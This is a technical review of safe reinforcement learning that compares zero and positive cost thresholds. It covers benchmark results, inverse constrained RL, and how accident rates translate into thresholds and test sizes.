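*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested five safe learning methods on six tasks, with five seeds each. The tasks included keeping a pole upright, flying a quadrotor along a path and driving in traffic. The aim was a final policy with no violations.

They explain that a threshold near zero on the whole episode is hard to learn from because the agent almost always breaks it somewhere over thousands of steps, and the total doesn't show which action was to blame. They therefore limited the expected discounted cost from every state the agent visits, and set that limit at 0.1 rather than zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, this rules out a violation that is certain to happen within the next 229 steps, but it can permit an immediate violation with a probability of up to 10%.

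Their own method, Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), works in two stages. A neural network trained with a fixed penalty proposes an action, and a second stage adjusts the action in up to 20 small steps until its predicted cost is within the limit. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation after training:

| Task | USL | Lagrangian | Feasible Actor-Critic | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
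| Running with a speed limit | 0.63 | 27.17 | 1.07 | 95.34 |
| Balancing a pole | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 12.89 |
| Flying along a path | 0.17 | 5.77 | 6.33 | 48.40 |
| Navigation from Safety Gym | 1.49 | 2.47 | 1.84 | 5.41 |
| Pushing a cube with a robot arm | 0.17 | 6.28 | 3.48 | 12.56 |
| Driving | 0.85 | 1.85 | 0.66 | 3.81 |

Zhang and colleagues describe USL's costs as almost zero, which is fair for the pole task, but 1.49% of a 1,000-step navigation episode is about 15 violations. USL also earned less than half the unconstrained agent's return on the navigation task, 6.4 against 13.7. On the robot-arm task, USL did better than the unconstrained agent, scoring 0.96 against 0.16.

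Both stages were necessary. On the running task, violations occurred in 5% of steps with the penalty alone, 39% with the adjustment alone, and 0.63% with both. All three versions used the same limit, so this difference also comes from how the method enforces the constraint.

### A threshold just above zero for driving

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) test a threshold close to zero in simulated traffic. They assign a cost of 10 to a collision, leaving the road or a serious traffic offence, and set the threshold at 0.01. If we ignore discounting, this permits one such event per 1,000 episodes, or two in the 2,000 test episodes they ran for each scenario.

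The paper's algorithm, COX-Q, exceeded that rate in all three scenarios. It had 14 unsafe episodes at an intersection, 21 at a T-junction and 103 when overtaking, while a standard Lagrangian method had 53, 81 and 196 in the same scenarios. Another method, ORAC, looks as good as COX-Q at overtaking if only collisions are counted, because the two had about the same number, but ORAC also ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 episodes.

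The simulator may be part of the problem. Other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling, which makes some collisions hard to avoid. If no policy can avoid them all, a threshold of 0.01 may be impossible to meet however well the agent learns. Li and colleagues also trained each method only once per scenario, so the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

### What an allowance of 15 bought

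To see what a positive threshold would change, Wagner and colleagues retrained four of their baselines on four tasks with a limit of 15. The table gives the results for two of them, with the value at a threshold of 0 before the arrow and the value at 15 after it:

| Task | CPO: safety probability | CPO: safe reward | TRPO-Lagrangian: safety probability | TRPO-Lagrangian: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
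| Swimmer Velocity | 99% → 0.1% | −3.8 → 0.0 | 33% → 0% | 1.3 → 0.0 |
| Car Circle | 99% → 54% | 0.96 → 8.3 | 81% → 44% | 11 → 6.8 |
| Point Push | 77% → 61% | −1.2 → 0.24 | 78% → 64% | −0.49 → 0.29 |
| Point Goal | 86% → 69% | −1.3 → 0.29 | 79% → 82% | 0.09 → −0.18 |

Swimmer Velocity shows the difference between the two kinds of constraint most clearly. With CPO, almost no episodes had a violation at a threshold of zero, but almost all did at a threshold of 15. This change is far too large for noise between seeds to explain. A swimmer that exceeds the speed limit for 15 steps in every episode satisfies the threshold of 15, yet its safety probability is zero.

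Changing the threshold had much less effect in Point Goal. TRPO-Lagrangian's safety barely changed between thresholds of 0 and 15, probably because its mean cost at a threshold of 0 was already 17, close to the limit of 15.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that the allowance made the baselines much less safe on the easier tasks without substantially improving their reward. Their figures for Car Circle don't fully support this. Safe reward rose from about 1 to 8.3 for CPO and from 0.5 to 11 for C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, even though far more of their episodes counted as zero. Both learned the task with an allowance, after largely failing to learn it without one.

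Safe reward is also the wrong measure of how much a cost allowance improves performance. A policy that uses its allowance in every episode has a safe reward of zero, no matter how well it does the task, so the swimmers' scores of zero don't measure how far they swam. Measuring the gain fairly would require the total reward, which the comparison leaves out.

The choice of algorithm could matter as much as the threshold. On Point Goal, CPO with a cost limit of 15 and SB-TRPO, which aims for zero cost, had similar shares of violation-free episodes (69% and 68%), but SB-TRPO had a safe reward of 1.6, compared with 0.29 for CPO.

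### One method at limits of 5, 20 and 40

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same method at three positive limits. It learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes instead of by trial and error. The table gives the reward, on a scale set by the lowest and highest returns for each task, followed by the mean cost per episode:

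| Limit | BallRun | DroneRun | BallCircle | DroneCircle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25, 0 | 0.32, 3.4 | 0.62, 0.3 | 0.49, 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.26, 1.2 | 0.38, 8.2 | 0.69, 11.6 | 0.53, 7.2 |
| 40 | 0.53, 28.4 | 0.38, 17.6 | 0.76, 25.6 | 0.65, 34.0 |

Reward mostly rises with the cost limit, as it should. In BallRun, though, it barely rises between limits of 5 and 20 and then doubles between 20 and 40, whereas in theory the first increases in the limit should add at least as much reward per unit as later ones.

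The method could have earned more reward at a limit of 20. If an operator uses the policy trained for a limit of 40 in 70% of episodes and the policy trained for a limit of 5 in the rest, the mean cost is about 20 and the mean reward about 0.45, well above the 0.26 that the method achieved when trained for 20. The flat stretch between 5 and 20 is therefore due to the learner, or to chance variation over three seeds and 20 test episodes each, and not to the limit itself. Anyone who trains at several thresholds to estimate how much reward is lost to a tighter limit can wrongly attribute such a flat stretch to the limit.

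The averages also hide differences between runs. On DroneRun with a limit of 5, the method met the limit on average, but probably not in every run. Its cost averaged 0.68 times the limit with a standard deviation of 1.18, which one run at about twice the limit and two near zero would produce.

Chemingui and colleagues also tested FISOR, a method designed to produce policies with no violations, against the limit of 5. Its cost was zero, to two decimal places, on three of eight tasks, but its mean costs on BallRun and DroneRun were 6.4 and 12.6, which exceeded even this looser limit. The constraint a method is designed to meet is therefore a poor guide to the costs of the policy it produces.

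### Mean cost and the worst episodes

An agent can meet a positive threshold on average and still far exceed it in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming illustrate this with a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well below the limit of 25, but the cost in each of its worst 10% of episodes is four times the limit.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, make the related criticism that an expected-cost limit does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of costly steps, because they consider consecutive violations more serious than scattered ones.

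To find out how large the problem is in practice, Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms with a limit of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten most expensive:

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
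| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit of 25. In eight of the nine rows the mean cost also exceeds 25, so these policies didn't meet even the soft constraint. Only CPO on PointGoal1 kept its mean cost within the limit while exceeding it in its worst episodes, and it did the task badly.

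The soft constraint alone can't explain the three largest figures in the last column. If the mean cost is at most 25, the worst tenth of episodes can average at most 250, and only if every other episode has zero cost. All three figures are above 250, so the policies that produced them must have exceeded the limit.

Two features of the experiment may have raised the costs. Each run lasted one million steps, a twentieth of the training that Wagner and colleagues used. In the tests, the agents always took their policies' average action, although a policy can depend on randomness to stay within a soft limit.

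Li and colleagues show that a limit on mean cost is achievable on tasks of this kind. Across ten seeds, COX-Q's mean cost settled below a limit of 10 on five navigation tasks. The two studies use different set-ups, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues attribute the main difficulty to underestimated costs. Because violations are rare, the network that predicts them starts with predictions that are too low, and the agent exceeds its limit until they improve.

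### Tighter constraints on dense navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter constraints on PointGoal1, and repeated two of them on PointButton1:

- **Feasibility gating**, as in RESPO, lets the agent pursue reward only where it expects to avoid violations.
- **Budget as state**, as in Sauté RL, tells the agent how much of its 25 is left and penalises overspending.
- **A tail-driven multiplier** raises the price of cost in response to the most expensive recent episodes instead of the mean.
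- **A quantile critic** predicts a range of possible future costs for each action, so that the agent can avoid actions whose worst outcomes are expensive.

All four failed in the same way across 38 training runs. As the constraint became stricter, the return fell towards zero, but the worst 10% of episodes still had costs above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this may happen because the hazards lie where the robot has to go to do its task. That would explain the lost reward, but not why the costs stayed high after the robot had stopped attempting the task. A robot that stops inside a hazard would fit both observations, because it earns no reward and incurs a cost at every remaining step.

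Training, with one seed per setting, failed to produce a policy that obeys the per-episode budget. This doesn't show that the constraints are too weak, because an agent that obeyed this budget would keep even its worst episodes within 25.

Another test varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the worst-10% cost rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With 16 hazards, the return fell to 7 and the cost reached 397. The run with two hazards was an exception, with a return of −0.4 and a cost of 116. Each setting was run with only one seed, so individual results, including this exception, may be misleading.

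### Why the speed-limit tasks went better

On velocity tasks, agents could keep even their worst episodes within the limit and still earn a good return. Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, which combines a quantile critic with exploration that favours promising, low-cost actions. The table compares it with SAC-Lagrangian, averaged over three to five seeds:

| Task | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: worst 10% | SAC-Lagrangian: return | SAC-Lagrangian: worst 10% |
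|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

OQ-SAC kept its worst episodes within 25 on every seed for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and on four of five seeds for Walker2d. Neither method did this on any navigation task.

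The result is little evidence about how best to write a constraint, because OQ-SAC doesn't use the limit of 25 in training. It applies a fixed penalty per unit of cost, which Tetteh and Fleming set separately for each task. It had no violations on HalfCheetah, which fits the theoretical result that a large enough fixed penalty can enforce a hard constraint. The focus on worst outcomes was not essential on HalfCheetah or Hopper, where a version that penalised only the mean predicted cost also kept its worst episodes within the limit. That version earned more reward on Hopper.

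Tetteh and Fleming suggest that success depends on whether episodes that are both safe and rewarding occur often enough. OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes had both a cost within the limit and a high return. They present this as an association because control succeeded only on velocity tasks and failed only on navigation tasks, so any other difference between the two groups could be the cause.

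Training with a lower threshold can also protect against high-cost episodes. With a training threshold of 10 on HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian kept the cost of its worst 10% of episodes within 25 and had a return of 1,693. On Hopper, it met this limit with a training threshold of 5 and had a return of 1,000. PPO-Lagrangian also met the limit on Hopper with a training threshold of 5, but on HalfCheetah it failed at all three thresholds tested (25, 10 and 5). Each result comes from a single training run.

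## What can demonstrations reveal about whether a constraint is hard or soft?

In the experiments above, researchers wrote the cost function and chose the threshold. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) instead uses recordings of an expert, such as a human driver, to infer the costs that the expert was avoiding. A learner can often work out which actions the expert avoids, but it can learn much less about the threshold, because an expert who always acts the same way could be following a hard constraint or a soft one.

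ICRL methods usually assume that the learner knows the reward. Otherwise, as Gaurav and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell whether an expert is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or both.

### The loop between policy and cost

Liu and colleagues describe a learner that alternates between two steps. It finds the best policy under its current cost function, then raises the cost of whatever that policy does and the expert does not. On a grid, the first policy might go straight to the goal while the expert goes around. The learner marks the region on the straight path as forbidden and solves the problem again. If the new policy takes another shortcut that the expert doesn't use, the learner marks that too, and it continues until the two paths match.

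A learner that sees an expert avoid the shortest path could explain this with a penalty instead of a ban, but a penalty may not carry over to a new task. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest path has a reward of 10, the second shortest has a reward of 9, and the expert always takes the second. A penalty of 1.5 on the shortest path explains this choice as well as a ban does. If the second path's reward drops to 8 in a new task, an agent with the penalty takes the shortest path, which is still worth 8.5 after the penalty, while an agent with the ban still avoids it.

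### Why a zero threshold makes inference simpler

If ε = 0, every action in the demonstrations has zero cost, because an expert who obeys a hard constraint never incurs a cost. If an optimal expert never takes an action with a positive reward advantage, that action must have a cost or lead to one. The reward advantage A_r(s,a) is the extra return from taking action a once in state s and then following the expert's policy.

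If ε is above 0, the expert may sometimes take costly actions, so an action's presence in the data doesn't show that it has zero cost. But Yue and colleagues prove that if the expert never takes an action with a positive advantage, the expert's expected cost must be exactly ε. If it were lower, the expert could take that action with a small probability and get more reward without exceeding the threshold.

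### The feasible cost set

Yue and colleagues call a cost function feasible if it makes the expert's policy optimal. Many functions do, so they keep only those that make as few actions as possible costlier than the expert's own behaviour. Write V_c(s) for the expert's expected discounted cost from state s, and Q_c(s,a) for the same cost if the expert first takes action a. Their result sorts state-action pairs into three classes:

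| Class | Expert's behaviour | Condition on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-consistent | takes the action | Q_c = V_c |
| Constraint-violating | never takes it, although A_r > 0 | Q_c > V_c |
| Non-critical | never takes it, and A_r ≤ 0 | Q_c ≤ V_c |

All three conditions hold if Q_c(s,a) = V_c(s) + ζ(s,a)A_r(s,a), where the weight ζ is never negative and is positive wherever A_r is. Subtracting the expected cost after the first step leaves the cost of the action itself:

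$$c(s,a)=\zeta(s,a)\,A_r(s,a)+V_c(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_c(s').$$

The first term assigns cost to actions that offer reward the expert passed up. The other two account for the cost the expert incurs. Under a hard constraint, V_c is zero, so only the first term remains. Because costs cannot be negative, ζ must then be zero wherever A_r is negative.

In an example with four states, a robot starts in the pharmacy and leaves through the basement, the ward or the garden, after which the run ends. All rewards and costs occur when it leaves the pharmacy. The expert always leaves through the basement.

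| Route | Reward | A_r | Class | Cost if ε = 0 | Cost if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basement | 6 | 0 | expert-consistent | 0 | 2 |
| Ward | 10 | 4 | constraint-violating | above 0 | above 2 |
| Garden | 2 | −4 | non-critical | 0 | at most 2 |

With ζ = 0.25, the ward has a cost of 1 under the hard constraint and 3 under the soft one. The same demonstrations fit both, so they can't show whether the expert's threshold was hard or soft.

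The demonstrations also can't show whether the garden is forbidden, because the expert had no reason to go there. Yue and colleagues ran into this problem in two of their four grid tests, where the learner recovered only the constraints that affected the expert's behaviour.

For soft constraints, the three conditions aren't quite sufficient. Costs of 2 for the basement, 3 for the ward and 0 for the garden satisfy all of them. But a robot that takes the ward two times in three and the garden otherwise has an expected cost of 2 and an expected reward of 7.33, which is higher than the expert's 6. The proof by Yue and colleagues covers only one action at a time, so it leaves out combinations in which one action's low cost offsets another's high cost.

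The missing condition, from linear-programming duality, is that there must be a single multiplier λ for which no action's extra reward exceeds λ times its extra cost. If the garden has zero cost, the ward must have a cost of at least 4. This problem can't arise under a hard constraint, because the expert incurs no cost that it could reduce.

### Why the soft result needs a deterministic expert

If the expert randomises, only the average of Q_c over its actions has to equal V_c. The hospital robot that takes the ward on one trip in five has V_c = 2. If it takes the ward once and then follows its usual policy, Q_c is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If it takes the basement instead, Q_c is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The condition for expert-consistent actions would wrongly require Q_c to be 2 for both. Yue and colleagues therefore assume that the expert is deterministic whenever the constraint is soft.

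This assumption rules out most soft constraints. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so these policies have finitely many expected costs. If a threshold limits the reward and differs from all of these costs, the best policy has to randomise. In the earlier detour and shortcut example, this happens for every ε strictly between 0 and 0.1.

Randomising can also reveal a soft constraint. The hospital robot usually takes the basement and sometimes the ward, although the ward earns 4 more. Under a hard constraint, both routes would need to have zero cost, since the robot uses both, and an optimal robot would then always take the ward. So if an expert is exactly optimal and mixes actions with different returns, its constraint must be soft.

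Real experts make mistakes, and many ICRL methods allow for this by giving every permitted action some probability. This noise favours actions with higher reward, so it would not explain why the robot takes the ward route less often than the basement route. But an expert who tries to obey a ban on the ward but forgets it on one trip in five would produce the same data. Gaurav and colleagues give possible violations by the expert as one reason to learn soft constraints. The learned budget may then reflect the expert's lapses rather than an intended level of risk.

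### What missing behaviour can show

A small dataset can make a soft constraint look hard. Gaurav and colleagues use 50 trajectories per dataset in most of their experiments. An expert who commits a violation in 1% of episodes has about a 60% chance of committing none in 50 episodes.

Safe states can also look forbidden because no expert visited them. A common approach for hard constraints gives each permitted trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, and every other trajectory a probability of zero. Forbidding a state that no expert visited removes competing trajectories, which makes the demonstrations more likely. Maximising this likelihood alone would forbid every unvisited state, so these methods add forbidden states one at a time and stop when the gain in likelihood becomes small.

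*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method on a 6 × 6 grid with 20 demonstrations, half from an expert that preferred grass and half from one that preferred rocks. The method correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary tiles that neither expert had visited.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. With few demonstrations, the learned constraint is very strict and the resulting policy gets little reward. More demonstrations allow a looser constraint, so if the reward is too low, the user can tell that more data is needed.

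### How Gaurav and colleagues learn soft constraints

Gaurav and colleagues keep a growing set Π of policies and alternate between two problems:

$$\text{policy step: }\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ J_c(\pi)\le\varepsilon,$$

$$\text{cost step: }\max_c\min_{\pi\in\Pi}J_c(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ J_c(\pi_E)\le\varepsilon.$$

The policy step adds its solution to Π. The cost step then makes the lowest cost of any policy in Π as high as possible while keeping the expert's policy π_E within the threshold. In the pharmacy example, the first policy goes through the ward, so the cost step raises the ward's cost.

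They prove that this procedure ends with a policy that behaves like the expert's if rewards are nonnegative, there are finitely many policies, and no other policy earns exactly the expert's return. The last assumption is strong. It fails in the pharmacy example, where tossing a coin between the ward and the garden also earns the expert's return of 6.

The proof uses a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the expert's cost equals the threshold ε. Every policy that earns more than the expert exceeds the threshold, so the cost step can always rule out such policies. But this artificial cost exists for any expert with a positive return, so reproducing the expert's behaviour doesn't show that the learner has found the true cost.

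The practical version replaces the lowest-cost policy in the cost step with a weighted mixture of all policies found so far, with more weight on those least like the expert. This loses the guarantee, but in simulations on two grids and two pole-balancing tasks, the mean squared error of the learned costs was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for an earlier method that learns hard constraints. From recordings of highway traffic, where the true cost is unknown, the method inferred that drivers keep a gap of roughly three to four seconds.

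On one grid, some randomness in the environment reduced the error from 0.08, when the agent always moved as intended, to 0.02, when it slipped 10% of the time. The error was 0.08 again when the agent slipped 50% of the time. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that a few slips make the agent visit more states, but too many make the demonstrations noisy.

Gaurav and colleagues' method doesn't learn the threshold. They set it to 0.99 on the grids so that the agent could not enter any state with a cost of 1. This works for an agent that always follows the same path, but one that randomises could enter such a state in 99% of episodes without exceeding the threshold. In the pole-balancing tasks, the cart could start in a region that incurs a cost, so they tried thresholds of 30 and 50 and chose one for each task.

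### Why learned costs lead to thresholds just above zero

Neural networks that learn constraints often end in a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one strictly between 0 and 1. Subramanian and colleagues explain that if the network's output φ(s,a) is the estimated probability that a step is allowed, the natural cost is 1 − φ(s,a). With ε = 0, this cost gives a hard constraint only if φ is always exactly 0 or 1. A sigmoid never reaches either value, so practitioners typically set ε slightly above 0.

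Suppose the network gives every safe step φ = 0.999, and so a cost of 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.99, a long safe episode has a discounted cost of about 0.1, so even the expert would exceed a threshold of zero. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.15 to leave some room, a constraint meant to be hard becomes soft, because the remaining 0.05 allows a real violation with a cost of about 1 at the start of 5% of episodes.

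Without discounting, the small costs of 1,000 safe steps add up to 1, as much as a real violation. The designer could avoid this by rounding each output to 0 or 1 before setting ε = 0, but any dangerous step rounded to 0 would then add no cost.

Multiplying the outputs causes a similar problem. With φ = 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps, the estimated probability that the whole trajectory is safe is only 37%. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) warn that a single unfamiliar step can make a whole trajectory look unsafe, which makes agents overcautious. Their algorithm instead judges each state by how closely it resembles the demonstrations. It does not recover costs or thresholds.

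### Can a learner recover the threshold?

Demonstrations can't determine the cost function and the threshold together. As explained earlier, the feasible policies stay the same after multiplying both by one positive number or, in a process that never ends, adding a constant m to every step's cost and m/(1 − γ) to the threshold. The hospital robot's behaviour therefore fits all of these equally well:

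| Cost of a ward trip | Cost of a basement trip | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 7 |

Adding a positive constant to the cost of every step, and raising the threshold to match, also turns a threshold of zero into a positive one without permitting any new behavior. The learner can therefore classify a constraint as hard or soft only after fixing the cost of a safe step, normally at 0.

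Gaurav and colleagues argue that fixing the threshold in advance loses nothing if the learned cost can take any value. But their sigmoid keeps the cost below 1. When they raised the threshold on the grids from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99, the learner gave high costs to more states. Without the limit, it could have multiplied its original costs by three or six instead.

If the learner already knows the cost function, it can estimate the threshold ε from demonstrations. An expert who could get more reward by taking more risk must already be at the threshold, so its average cost is ε. For example, if each collision costs 1 and such an expert has 50 collisions in 1,000 episodes, ε is about 0.05. If more risk would not increase the expert's reward, its average cost gives only a lower bound on ε.

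Inferring the reward as well makes the problem harder. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the case in which the learner knows the constraint but not the reward. In its example, an expert has two actions and may use the second at most three-quarters of the time. Once the expert reaches that limit, raising the reward for the second action doesn't change the expert's behaviour, so the learner can't tell from the data how large that reward is.

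Recent methods still tend to have the user set the cost threshold, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) does when training its policy.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) infers a limit that applies to each step rather than to an expected total. When the form of the constraint is known, the method looks for the parameter values that make the expert's trajectory optimal. If a robot would get more reward by moving further left but always stops at −3, the limit is probably −3. If the demonstrations never reach the limit, many values fit them.

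When the constraint's form is unknown, a learned model of the robot's movements is used to generate trajectories that stay close to the demonstrations but would earn more reward. A neural network then learns to treat these trajectories as forbidden. This reasoning suits a hard constraint, but under a soft one the expert might be allowed to take some of them occasionally.

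## When should the threshold be zero, and how is a positive one chosen?

A zero threshold suits harms that no reward can justify and that a useful policy can avoid completely. For other harms, the designer needs a positive threshold, ideally derived from an accident rate people have agreed to accept. Researchers disagree about how many tasks allow a zero threshold, mainly because chance can make some harm unavoidable.

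### The argument for zero

Wagner and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to speak of an acceptable amount of cost when any cost is a catastrophe. A robot that works among people must not hit them, and a car must never break the speed and distance limits in safety-critical zones. A positive threshold misspecifies such a task because it permits some of the events the designer wants to rule out.

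They also object that a positive threshold mixes specifying the task with tuning the algorithm. A threshold should be set to what the designer will accept. If researchers instead adjust it for each environment until training goes well, as they would a learning rate, a reader who sees a limit of 15 can't know whether someone judged 15 violations tolerable or found that 15 gave the best results. The choice matters because some of their baselines became far less safe at a limit of 15 than at 0. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai and colleagues similarly complain that the threshold often needs a lot of tuning and prior knowledge of the environment.

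A zero threshold still requires tuning. When Wagner and colleagues raised SB-TRPO's safety bias from 0.6 to 0.9, the trained policies became safer and earned less reward, along a nearly straight line. The threshold stays at zero, but the choice of safety bias affects how many violations remain after a finite amount of training.

A designer with a positive threshold can also separate specification from tuning by recording two numbers, a requirement and a training threshold. The requirement comes from the risk that people accept and stays fixed during tuning. The training threshold can be lower, and engineers may adjust it until the finished policy passes a test against the requirement.

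### The argument for a positive threshold

The dispute over zero thresholds is about serious harm in a random environment. All sides accept positive thresholds for some other costs. A delivery robot allowed no tyre wear couldn't move, and Wagner and colleagues agree that soft constraints suit wear and battery use. Delay is similar.

Ganai and colleagues also object to positive thresholds for hard constraints, but they note that in many states even the best policy has some chance of becoming unsafe. They call a strict yes-or-no definition of safety "too conservative and impractical" in such settings. Suppose every trip by the hospital robot carries a one-in-a-million chance that someone steps out too late for it to stop. The only zero-cost policy is to stay at the charging dock, so with ε = 0 the robot delivers nothing.

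SB-TRPO's convergence guarantee doesn't help here, because the lowest-cost policy also stays at the dock. If people could trip over the docked robot too, the lowest cost would be positive, but the algorithm would still give up any amount of reward for the smallest reduction in risk.

A designer can keep the threshold at zero by redefining the violation, but this moves the judgement about acceptable risk from the threshold into the cost function. For example, the cost function could assign a cost only when the robot drives too fast for the visible distance or fails to brake as soon as its sensors detect someone. A robot that avoids both can make deliveries at zero cost. Any collisions it still has add no cost, so it has no incentive to make them rarer.

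The same problem can use both zero and positive thresholds. A zero threshold suits behavior the agent controls, such as braking on time, while a positive one suits outcomes that depend partly on chance, such as injuries. RESPO, an algorithm by Ganai and colleagues, can handle several hard and soft constraints at once and give the hard ones priority.

### From an accident rate to a threshold

If each collision costs 1 and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the average number of collisions per episode. A designer who will accept one collision per 10,000 episodes therefore sets

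$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{10{,}000}=0.0001.$$

Whether a threshold of ε = 0.0001 collisions per episode is strict depends on how many episodes the system will run. Suppose a hospital group has 500 robots, each working two shifts a day, and each shift is an episode. The fleet completes 365,000 shifts a year, so this threshold allows an average of 36.5 collisions a year. If the group will accept an average of only one a year, ε can be at most 1/365,000, or about 0.0000027.

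The cost function must count accidents the same way the accident rate does. If the simulator adds cost at every step of contact, as Safety Gymnasium does, one 20-step collision per 10,000 episodes has an expected cost of 0.002 per episode, and a threshold of 0.0001 would be 20 times too strict. Adding cost only at the first step of contact avoids the problem.

A learning algorithm may be unable to use such a small threshold directly. At one collision per 10,000 episodes, a training run of 20,000 episodes, the length Wagner and colleagues used, would contain about two collisions, far too few to estimate whether the collision rate was above or below the threshold. The algorithm would need a more frequent signal, such as a cost for near misses, and the designer would have to check the collision rate separately.

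### How many test episodes support the claim

Suppose a finished policy completes n independent test episodes without a collision. If its true collision probability were 0.0001 or more, the chance of this would be at most (1 − 0.0001)^n. For 95% confidence that the probability is lower, this chance must be at most 5%:

$$(1-0.0001)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999}\approx 29{,}956.$$

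About 30,000 collision-free episodes are therefore enough. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the threshold. If the test does include collisions, it has to be longer:

| Episodes with a collision | Test episodes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The tester has to fix the number of episodes beforehand, because extending the test after each collision gives a bad policy extra chances to pass.

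The fleet of 500 robots would complete 30,000 shifts in a month, while a single robot would need 41 years. A policy must also be much safer than the threshold, with about one collision in 284,000 episodes, to have a 90% chance of passing without a collision.

This calculation limits the share of episodes with a collision. It gives the same limit on expected cost only if an episode can contain at most one collision. If an episode could contain up to 1,000 collisions, the tester would need about 30 million collision-free episodes to establish an expected cost below 0.0001 without further assumptions. The result also assumes that the test episodes resemble those in deployment and that the policy is not retrained after testing.

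No finite number of test episodes can confirm that a policy meets a threshold of zero. After n episodes without a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision probability is about 3/n, which is always above zero. A policy that collides in one of every 100n episodes on average would pass the same test about 99% of the time. A single collision, however, proves that the probability isn't zero. Confirming zero requires an argument about which states can follow each action, and the conclusion is only as reliable as the model used in that argument.

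### One policy for many thresholds

Most algorithms train a policy for one threshold, so changing the threshold requires retraining. In *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead train a policy that takes the remaining cost budget as an input. Their example is a self-driving car that must adapt when the speed limit changes.

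The method learns from recorded episodes and treats each episode's total cost as the budget its driver had. An episode with a cost of 12 becomes an example of how to act with a budget of 12, and each cost reduces the remaining budget. One neural network generates additional states and actions, and another identifies those whose cost would exceed a given budget. The method deliberately overestimates their cost, which steers the policy away from them. After training, an operator can enter a budget that wasn't in the training data.

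Setting a target cost doesn't guarantee that a policy will meet it. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses policies that take a target reward and a target cost and imitate recorded episodes that match both. Its upper bound on the gap between target and outcome grows as the share of matching episodes shrinks. If that share falls from 10% of the data to 1%, the bound rises by a factor of about 8.5. A request for high reward at zero cost is therefore least reliable where few recorded episodes achieved both.

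Simple imitation also treats the reward and cost targets alike, although the goal is to maximise reward and limit cost. Bai and colleagues add a cost penalty that adjusts automatically during training, and they give more weight to episodes with both high reward and low cost.

### Thresholds that an agent has to estimate

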